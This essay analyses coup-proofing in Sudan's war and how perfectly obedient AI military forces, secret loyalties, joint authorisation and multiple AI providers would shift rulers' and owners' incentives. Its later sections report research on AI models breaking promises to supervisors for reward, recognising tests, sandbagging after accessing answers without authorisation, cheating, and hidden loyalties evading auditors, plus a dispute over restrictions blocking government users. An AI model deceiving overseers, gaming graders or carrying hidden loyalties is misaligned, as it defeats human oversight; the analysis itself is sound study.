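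The war interrupted the generals' gold income only briefly. Official production in army-held areas recovered to 64 tonnes in 2024. UN experts put RSF output that year at about 10 tonnes, worth $860 million, although Soliman and Baldo think this estimate is far too high. Gold gave both forces money to keep fighting while other producers could not work. People close to the RSF could also keep their wealth somewhere safer, and commanders with houses abroad have less reason to want reliable courts at home. According to allAfrica's *New Report Alleges 'RSF-Linked Network Tied to $24 Million UAE Property Portfolio'*, an RSF-linked company spent just over $5 million on two villas in the UAE.

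### Foreign patrons and the war in late 2026

Hemedti's mutiny in 2006 lasted six months because he had no patron and no money. His war with the army is in its fourth year. Gold explains part of the difference, but he also has foreign help, so Sudan is a poor guide to what a counterweight could do alone. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that people and companies linked to the UAE had played a significant role in supplying the RSF with foreign contractors and support (McNeil, *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan*, 2026). These contractors included up to 2,000 former Colombian military contractors, some of whom operated drones and artillery (Global Issues, *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds*, 2026). The UAE denies arming either side. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army.

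The gold trade does not follow these alliances. Sudan's army-controlled government took the UAE to court in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide, but Sudan's largest gold producer operates in army territory and belongs to a company based in Dubai. That company denies any link to the UAE government or to military funding.

The army retook Khartoum in 2025, and the RSF captured El Fasher that October after an 18-month siege. By late November 2026 the army was advancing towards Darfur while the RSF gained ground near Ethiopia. The war had killed nearly 60,000 people, perhaps many more, and displaced about 13 million, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026).

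Senior RSF commanders were changing sides almost every week, often with hundreds of fighters. Cameron Hudson, a former American official, told the Associated Press that the RSF is vulnerable to defections because it is largely a tribal alliance held together by money. One commander who left in October accused Hemedti of concentrating power among his relatives. Burhan has offered the defectors an amnesty and places in the army, which already relies on allied militias and former Darfur rebels for much of its ground fighting. If the new arrivals keep their own men and weapons, he too will have to pay and balance several armed forces.

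## What obedient AI forces would change

General Burhan is offering amnesties and army posts to RSF commanders because they can take their men to whichever side suits them. If those men were machines that always obeyed him, he would not need to win over their commanders. This section assumes that AI-run forces obey the ruling faction, the small group that jointly holds power, perfectly and permanently. Nobody knows whether they would, or whom they would obey if the faction's members turned against each other. But the assumption helps separate the harms of coup-proofing that come from soldiers' ambitions from those that would remain even if soldiers had no ambitions.

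### What armies automate in late 2026

Real armies are far from having obedient AI forces. Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, and the monthly total rose from 7,511 to 31,769, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. But few robots fight. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat.

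Armed robots have a mixed record. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, which Ukrainian commandos had raided two years earlier. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that a bigger attempt failed when Russian drones defeated the robots. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian effort to push back Russian forces in the Donbas, robots went in first to clear the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026).

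People steer most of these machines remotely, but not all. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had mapped the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and drones instead of steering.

Drones are further along. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can recognise targets and guide themselves to them. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) said in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly operate together within a few years. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. AI picked the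 targets, though people had chosen the area and launched the drones.

Ground robots have spread faster than even enthusiasts expected. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, recalls predicting eight years earlier that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. Ukraine is already building them in those numbers, according to Axe. The United States still requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over autonomous weapons, and France insists on a human in the decision-making loop, as Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports.

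For a ruler who fears a coup, the number of robots matters less than the number of people who must cooperate before a force can act. A remotely operated machine gun has an operator who can refuse to fire or side with the plotters. Partial automation may even give a few people more power. If 20 operators can move the supplies that 300 drivers and porters used to carry, the ruler depends more on each operator than he did on each driver or porter.

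### The argument that rulers will stop needing soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. The paper is about future AI that would surpass top human experts and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Such systems could have singular loyalty, obeying one person or small group above the law and everyone else. A ruler would not have to earn and keep their allegiance, as he does with soldiers. After a coup, he could replace even the allies who had helped him, and might stay in power indefinitely.

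Forethought is mainly worried about leaders who stage coups, including in democracies, whereas coup-proofing rulers want to prevent them. A force that cannot refuse its leader's orders would help with both, since it could not betray him either. According to the paper, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. If so, a ruler might get much of the benefit by automating only his guard, which is small and has a fixed place to defend.

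The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that automation could shrink the coalition a dictator needs. A dictator now needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and they can abandon or overthrow him. With a loyal automated army, police force and bureaucracy, he could manage with far fewer supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that human supporters' loyalty may waver, while a regime could store and copy an AI system's values unchanged, as religions have done with scripture.

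Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, identify two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. A government that does too much harm to its soldiers, or to the part of the population they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or let someone else do so. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Successfully controlled AI systems would not form their own power bases, take bribes or object on principle. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people, including rulers, could gradually lose influence to AI systems, a possibility that the assumption of perfect obedience rules out.

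There is plenty of historical evidence that rulers depend on soldiers, but it is less clear how much that dependence restrains them. Romania's army stopped shooting at protesters in 1989, but the RSF attacked protesters in Khartoum in 2019. Soldiers' unwillingness to attack has protected citizens only some of the time, and obedient machines would remove that protection.

### What a ruler could stop doing

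A perfectly obedient force gains nothing from taking power, so the no-coup condition holds without any rent, even if the force would be certain to win. The ruler no longer has to reduce a coup's chance of success by splitting the army or depriving it of resources.

A ruler with obedient AI forces could have a much stronger army, even when he was unsure of his enemy's strength. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, that uncertainty forces him to keep his army weak. Paine's problem, that soldiers may stand aside during an uprising to protect their careers, would also disappear, because machines have no careers.

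Coups by people elsewhere in the state would also become harder. An automated guard would have no undecided officers who might switch sides when plotters announced victory on television, so the plotters would have to defeat it.

The ruler would save the loyalty pay but still have to pay for the machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running one robot all year would cost about $158,000 at $18 an hour and $8,800 at $1. At the lower price, 3,000 robots would cost about $26 million a year, compared with the $80 million that the guard's cement monopoly took from buyers in the earlier example. Combat losses would add to the cost. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, whose rescue took seven robots because the Russians destroyed the first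 six.

Buyers of cement would not necessarily benefit. The ruler could keep the monopoly and take the $80 million himself. But he had granted the monopoly partly because his tax officials were unreliable. If AI also collected his taxes honestly, he could raise the same sum in ways that harmed construction less.

Obedient AI forces would also remove the limit set by the size of the community of trust. Saddam's tribe had perhaps 2,800 men of the right age in a country of 20 million. To police that country at 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, a ruler needs a force of 400,000. If the force were made up of machines, the tribe could supervise all of it, with each man responsible for about 143 machines. If the machines were fully autonomous, the tribe would not need to supply any men.

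Ordinary members of the ruler's trusted group would be worse off with obedient AI forces, because a ruler who needs their sons as soldiers has a reason to look after the group. With such forces, Bashar al-Asad might have neglected the Alawites at no risk to himself.

Finally, a ruler would no longer have to sacrifice competence for loyalty. He could put the most capable systems in command, let units exercise together and share information among them. According to Bidochko, Ukrainian officers told interviewers that robots had given a battle captain a shared live picture of the front, and that junior officers could act without waiting for approval from above. A ruler who feared his officers would hesitate to give them that much information and freedom. He could safely give it to obedient machines, and he would not have to choose between guarding against coups in the capital and guarding against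 rebellion in the provinces. The people of a rebellious province would then face a much more effective army.

He might still keep several forces for different jobs, as India does. They would just have no reason to watch one another.

### What tanks suggest about robots

Armies have replaced men with machines before. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) counted armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in armies around the world from 1979 to 2019. They tested whether armies with more vehicles staged more coups, as the standard image of tanks in the streets suggests.

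The study found that countries with more mechanised armies had a lower risk of coup attempts. In its model, going from no armoured vehicles to about three per 100 soldiers lowers the predicted yearly risk of an attempt from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent. At least one attempt occurred in 155 of the 6,153 country-years in the data, or 2.5 per cent. Mechanisation had no effect on whether attempts succeeded.

Choulis and colleagues considered whether new equipment keeps officers happy, but the result held when they controlled for military spending. They prefer the explanation that tanks make a botched coup more destructive. If half the army joins and half resists, armoured units may fight each other in the capital. Tank columns are also easy to spot and usually start from bases outside the city, which gives loyal troops and civilians time to block them. In Turkey in 2016, crowds stopped many tanks from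 leaving their bases. In Ghana in 1966, the plotters attacked the president's residence with infantry to avoid detection.

Knowing how mechanised an army is helps only a little in predicting when coups will happen. Choulis and colleagues tested how well their model ranked country-years by coup risk on data not used to fit it, with a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.822 with mechanisation and 0.817 without it, and in three of ten runs the model did better without it. Influence may also run the other way, because rulers who trust their armies may buy them more tanks. A model that allowed for influence in both directions gave the same result, but such models depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

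The study shows that an army can gain firepower without becoming more likely to attempt a coup. This finding applies less well to AI, because the proposed mechanism depends on soldiers' fear of killing one another. Plotters who controlled obedient machines would not need crews, who might refuse to fire on comrades. If the other side's forces were also machines, the plotters would risk equipment and perhaps civilian lives, but not their own soldiers. More firepower could then stop lowering the risk of coups, or even raise it. Tanks lowered that risk while people still drove them, and an army with three vehicles per 100 soldiers still has many people.

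Choulis and colleagues also cite research that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, and conclude that rulers who mechanise may lower their risk of a coup but raise their risk of a rebellion. AI forces might not raise the risk of rebellion if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, they come with surveillance that can predict unrest and shut it down.

### What owners would gain

None of this research measures what happens to property when armed forces stop needing pay, so the claims here about owners are inferences from the earlier arguments about tolls, patrons and how long the ruler expects to stay in power.

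Owners would have fewer armed men to pay. On the road in the earlier example, a ruler whose machines charged exactly what he told them to would set one toll of 50, instead of the 80 that four rival forces took between them, and 50 trips would survive instead of 20. He would charge less if he also taxed the traders' profits. At a toll of *P*, the traders who still use the road gain (100 − *P*)²/2 between them. If he takes a third of that in tax, he collects

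*P*(100 − *P*) + (1/3) × (100 − *P*)²/2,

which is highest at a toll of 40, and 60 trips survive.

Obedient AI forces posted along roads and rivers would also follow the ruler's orders. They would have stopped charging boats fees on the Congo when the 2014 decree required it.

A safer ruler also has more reason to wait for tax revenue. In the earlier example, raising his chance of lasting another year from 95 to 99 per cent increases the value of taxing a mill from about 103 to 168, while seizing it still brings only 60. He would also have less need for quick cash, because he would not have to strip a mill to pay his guard a bonus. And owners would not have to fear a war between his forces, like the one in which many owners in Khartoum lost everything they had.

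### What owners would lose

A ruler with obedient AI forces would have no commanders to fear, so property owners who rely on a commander's protection would lose it. Their competitors might welcome this. But if Svolik is right that only the threat of replacement restrains a dictator, other powerful owners would lose a safeguard too.

Officers who own businesses would be particularly at risk of losing them. Iran's Revolutionary Guards hold refineries and oil contracts partly because the state needs the Guards. A ruler who no longer needed armed men's loyalty would get nothing in return for such holdings and could take them back. Officers would probably see this coming and might strike before the machines arrived, much as Ghana's officers struck when Nkrumah enlarged his guard.

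Past governments also relied on people to seize property, and Kulveit and colleagues note that those people kept some influence over what happened. This protection is easy to exaggerate, because soldiers who profit from looting do not refuse to loot. In Sudan, the owners' main problem was that nobody could stop the soldiers.

Olson's argument that a secure ruler will tax rather than steal assumes that a mill produces less after the ruler takes it, because he cannot run it as well as its owner could. AI could undermine that assumption, which would be a more serious loss for property owners. This is an inference from Olson's reasoning, and no data yet exist to test it.

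Suppose a mill earns its owner $150,000 a year, and the ruler takes 40 per cent of that, or $60,000, in tax. If his officials seized the mill and ran it badly, it might earn only $45,000, so he leaves it alone. If AI could run it as well as the owner does, seizing it would bring him the full $150,000 a year. Expecting to rule for a long time would then no longer give him a reason to leave the mill with its owner, because he would collect either income for as long as he stayed in power. A longer rule would increase the total from both, but seizure would still bring in two and a half times as much as the tax.

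The ruler also has to consider future mills. Seizing an existing mill gains him $90,000 a year, but if that frightens off investors who would have built two more, he loses $120,000 a year in tax and does better not to seize it. This restraint also depends on how much he needs investors. If the state has the capital, and AI can choose the sites and design the mills, he can build them himself. Owners would keep some protection where they had knowledge that the AI lacked, or had money abroad that he wanted to attract.

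Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-run states to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Rentier states still use some of that income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A ruler with obedient AI forces would have less reason to share even that much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring very rapid growth, and a ruler who was already extremely rich might not want the flour mill. But its owner could not count on that.

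The ruler would benefit if he could make a binding commitment not to seize property, since investors would then build and pay tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make commitments strongly binding, for example through a treaty that verifiably restricted two countries' automated armies. In principle, a ruler could likewise build forces that refused to seize property without a court order, but they would no longer be perfectly obedient. Perfectly obedient forces would free him from fear of his guards, but owners would have less reason to trust his promises because he could withdraw their protection at any time.

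For the original $1 million mill, much depends on whether the ruler still needs its owner. The investor's discount rate is still 10 per cent, and the tolls and risks are made up.

| Situation | Income after tolls | Yearly risk of seizure | Value of the mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival human forces | $120,000 | 5% | $800,000 |
| Obedient AI forces, and the ruler needs owners | $140,000 | 1% | $1.27 million |
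| Obedient AI forces, and AI runs mills as well as owners do | $140,000 | 10% | $700,000 |

She builds only in the second situation. With obedient forces, she can tolerate a risk of up to 4 per cent a year, and nearly all of that risk now comes from one man's decision.

AI may learn to run mills before it can replace soldiers. Handling a mill's orders, prices and accounts is mostly desk work. Forethought acknowledges that building robots able to match people at all physical tasks still requires significant technological progress. In that case, owners would first face a period when armed men still wanted rents but no longer needed anyone's help to run what they took.

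## Who could still turn AI forces against the ruling faction

Even a perfectly obedient AI force obeys whoever its makers and operators have set it to obey. The people who train the AI, update and repair it, or hold the codes that authenticate orders might turn it against the ruler, as a disloyal guard commander does with his troops. A ruler who got rid of his guards would therefore have to watch or pay these people instead.

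### The people behind the machines

Developers decide what a system does when its orders conflict. Software needs updates, so maintainers can change that behavior later, and one update may reach every machine in the force. Anyone who holds command credentials can give orders that the machines accept as the ruler's. Suppliers can withhold chips, computing power or spare parts. Foreign intruders might disable the force or take control of part of it.

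The no-coup condition applies to engineers as well as generals. If one chief engineer can change whom the force obeys, and this gives him the same 60 per cent chance of a successful coup as the single army in the earlier example, the ruler must pay him the same $52 million. Even an engineer who doesn't want to rule could sell control to someone who does, as the Praetorians did.

The ruler can avoid this cost by dividing the work so that no engineer's chance of success exceeds one in six, because fear of punishment is then enough to deter them. This works only if the engineers do not collude, and people who maintain the same system have innocent reasons to meet every day. Foreign intruders are harder to deter, because the ruler can neither pay them a salary nor easily imprison them.

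A few hundred engineers are easier to watch than an army, but harder to replace with relatives. Saddam's tribe had enough men to fill a few hundred posts, but probably not enough who could have trained an advanced AI system. A ruler would again have to choose between competence and loyalty, or buy his AI from a foreign company he could not control.

### A government's dispute with its developer

In 2026 the US government, though not a coup-proofing dictatorship, treated an AI developer as a danger to the country's armed forces. Anthropic's Claude models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using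 its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California calls the record behind these actions "slim".

That court struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority took seriously the prospect that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply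 chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about how much power the developer had. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer disputed claims that the company wanted an "operational veto" and might have hidden restrictions in its software. He said it could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AFPI, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A ruler who feared a coup would probably see such a supplier the same way he sees a general whose loyalty he cannot check.

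Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of its models was closer to a soldier refusing to fire on a crowd than to a coup. Citizens may be glad that someone can still refuse. If AI forces replace soldiers, some of the soldiers' power to refuse could pass to the companies that build those forces. But a government can write contracts that remove that power, and the Pentagon has since made deals with other companies that appear to give it more control.

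Replacing a developer also takes longer than dismissing a general. In September, more than six months after the dispute became public, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Toh and Mullins (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*) doubted that the military had freed itself from Anthropic's technology and argued that it depends just as heavily on other companies. The military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. For example, Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform developed with public money, and licenses it to the military.

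A developer may also have better AI than the ruler who buys from it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and found little governance of that use. They recommend rules on who may use such systems and a board to oversee them. Without such measures, a ruler might have to rely on the developer's own AI to check what the developer sold him.

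### When the faction has several members

A ruling faction has several members, and a force perfectly loyal to one of them threatens the others. Svolik distinguishes a dictator's problem of controlling the population from his problem of sharing power with his allies. The dictator may increase his power in steps that his allies notice only once they can no longer remove him.

Suppose a president, an interior minister and a party secretary each receive 30 of the 90 million dollars a year that power brings them. The president orders an AI force that will obey only him. Once it arrives he can take nearly everything, and the other two expect to be left with 5 each. If they act together beforehand, they have an even chance of removing him and sharing the 90, and failure would cost each of them 10. Acting is worth

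0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 10 = 17.5

to each, so they try to remove him. He could prevent this by promising them 20, but only if they believed that he would still pay once he had the machines. Hemedti had the same reason to distrust a quick merger with Sudan's army.

The president therefore has a selfish reason to share control of the force before it exists. He could do this by requiring several people to approve its orders, giving each member a separate force, or binding the machines to rules.

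### Joint authorisation

Forethought's 2025 paper suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders approved by several people. Bigger changes to their goals would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. A faction could do the same by giving each member a key, though it would be hard to choose how many keys an order needs.

Take a faction of five. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to use the force in a coup, and a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

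| Keys needed | Chance that enough members would join a coup | Chance that too few can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The compromise of requiring three of the five keys is less safe than the calculation suggests, because members of a faction talk to one another and any three could use the force against the other two. Requiring all five keys would prevent that, but it would also let any one member block every order. A plotter with a few hundred human soldiers could then keep the machines out of the fight by withholding his key.

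Joint authorisation is slow because people have to be found and persuaded. It also requires everyone to trust the engineers who maintain the locks.

### A separate force for each member

Separate forces would avoid the delay, since each member could act alone. They would also remove the need to trust a common lock, but the members would keep the peace only if they feared one another enough. This arrangement is a form of counterbalancing in which politicians, rather than generals, control the rival forces.

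If the three members have forces of equal strength, and the odds follow relative strength as in McMahon and Slantchev's model, two allies have a two-thirds chance of beating the third. Victory would give each ally 45, so attacking is worth two-thirds of that, or 30, to each. They already have 30 each, so even small losses from fighting would deter them. If an upgrade doubles the strength of the allies' machines, their chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and attacking is worth 36 to each.

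Rivals can usually see human forces grow, because they can count barracks and recruits. Better software might change the balance without anyone outside noticing, which would make Svolik's problem of late discovery worse. The members could agree to inspect one another's systems, but inspectors would learn the weaknesses of the forces they inspected.

Forethought suggests dividing command differently, so that junior officers each direct a small group of machines and a general can use many of them only through those officers. Orders would take longer to carry out, and the officers could refuse them. The ruler would regain a human check on his rivals but lose much of what he had hoped to gain from automation.

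### Machines bound by rules

A faction might instead build a force that refuses any order, from anyone, to arrest a member without a trial. Such a force could act quickly when the rule was clear. Members would no longer have to trust one another's intentions, but they would have to trust whoever writes the rules and whoever interprets them.

The law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when two people may each claim to be the lawful president. Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear cases and finds dangers in each. If the machines follow what the people who wrote the rules intended, those people gain too much power, because they may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If the machines follow a committee's rulings without limit, the committee could stage a coup. If the machines interpret the text themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought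 recommends testing the system on a very large number of strange cases before deploying it, which would reduce surprises but not eliminate them.

It also raises, more tentatively, a ban on firing AI weapons at a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then deal with any uprising, which would bring back the guardianship dilemma for a dictator. He would be unlikely to accept the ban unless his allies forced him to.

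### Secret loyalties

All these arrangements depend on the faction knowing whom the machines obey. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The model might act on the loyalty only in response to a narrow trigger, or it might judge for itself when and how to help that actor. A secret loyalty differs from an accidental fault because someone benefits from it.

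The danger is no longer wholly hypothetical. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with publicly available weights, and that auditors who can only observe a model's answers fail to detect them. They also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither finding involves a weapon, and consulting someone's opinions is far from helping him take power.

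Forethought worries most about leaders of AI companies, particularly if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of systems to the next before a military inspected any of them. Auditors would be more likely to find it if they could examine the model's internals, training data and training code. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse such access, and a ruler who demanded it would need auditors he trusted.

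### Several providers as counterweights

To limit the harm from hidden loyalties in military AI, Forethought proposes that governments buy it from several independent providers, so that no one provider could supply enough subverted machines for a coup. It also proposes that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage one. This is a deliberate use of counterbalancing, because the forces would have different suppliers and commanders, and each is meant to be too weak to win alone. Forethought cites De Bruin's book on counterbalancing.

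Officers in a rival force resist a coup partly because they expect to lose their jobs if it succeeds. An AI system has no job to lose, so it resists only if its designers have prepared it to. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, says that secret control of 10 per cent of the systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

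The effect of a second and third provider therefore depends on what their machines do. Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of having been subverted:

| Arrangement | Chance that a hidden plotter has enough machines |
|---|---|
| One provider | 5% |
| Three independent providers, and the others resist | 0.7% |
| Three independent providers, and the others do nothing | 14% |
| Three providers that all use the same underlying model | 5%, if the fault is in the model |

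A plotter needs at least two of the three AI forces if the others would resist a coup. If they would stand by, he needs only one, and he can try to gain control of any of the three. But setting the forces to resist could start a war in the capital if two of them disagree about who is the lawful ruler.

The last row concerns whether systems built on the same model would check one another. They might catch faults that their separate companies introduced later, but all of them would share any loyalty hidden in the original model. Forethought similarly argues that if every manufacturer used one project's AI to design its weapons, that project might still be able to subvert them all. Counting companies would then overstate a ruler's protection, much as researchers could learn little about whether a palace had a guard by counting armed organisations.

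The Pentagon now wants several models, for reasons other than coup-proofing. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often, and he praised different models for different tasks. His remarks suggest that a large military can manage several suppliers, though they concern office and analysis tools as well as targeting, and none of these is a robotic force. The models may also be less separate than they look. Toh and Mullins describe Maven as a platform that has housed models from more than one company, so its owner could in principle become a common point of failure.

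### How obedient AI is in 2026

Faults can also spread without anyone planting them if companies train their models in similar ways. AI developers use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only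 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

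These results come from intermediate versions without the safety training given to released models, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. But they argue that ordinary safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that seeks reward and a model that shares its developers' aims behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Some models also recognised the researchers' tests as tests and chose their answers accordingly. A ruler who tested his machines in exercises would have the same difficulty, because they might pass every exercise and still behave differently in a coup, when it was no longer clear who was judging them.

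Højmark and colleagues collect similar signs from models that companies released or described in 2026. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also reported that a Claude Mythos model accessed a task's correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluation group METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

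In these cases, AI systems cheated at assigned work, but none switched to serving someone else. The cases do show that rulers cannot yet count on AI to obey perfectly. Anthropic itself has said that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons.

### Whether machine loyalty is loyalty

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Such states control people with threats and with appeals to honour, sacrifice and the party. In his view, neither can make autonomous AI loyal, because nobody can imprison it and it can only imitate commitment.

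With AI forces, the ruler loses both of his usual tools for meeting the no-coup condition, since he can neither raise a machine's pay nor make it fear punishment. If the machines stop obeying him, he can only try to retrain them or switch them off. Forethought recommends an off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement, but whoever holds it could also leave the ruler without an army during a coup.

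A ruler could reply that he has no use for honour for its own sake. Rifaat al-Asad had every reason to be loyal to his brother and still sent troops into Damascus. A machine that feels nothing would serve the ruler better if it obeyed more reliably than officers do, and he could still pay or punish the people who build and command it.

This reply is persuasive only if the machines' failures do not all happen together. Suppose a ruler has 100 human commanders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of disobeying in a crisis. He can expect to lose five and has almost no chance of losing half. If he replaces them with 100 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of a failure affecting every copy, his average loss falls to one, but he now has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 in each crisis. Over twenty such crises, the chance of at least one total failure is about 18 per cent.

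Human officers do not act independently either, because they watch one another and join the side that seems to be winning. Romania's army abandoned Ceaușescu more or less as a whole. If a ruler's human forces would desert him together in 3 per cent of crises, machines that would do so in 1 per cent are still the better choice. Nobody has measured this rate for an armed AI force, and a ruler could learn it only by surviving several crises. Until then he might keep some human guards as a precaution, and he would have to pay them rents again if their chance of seizing power rose above one in six.
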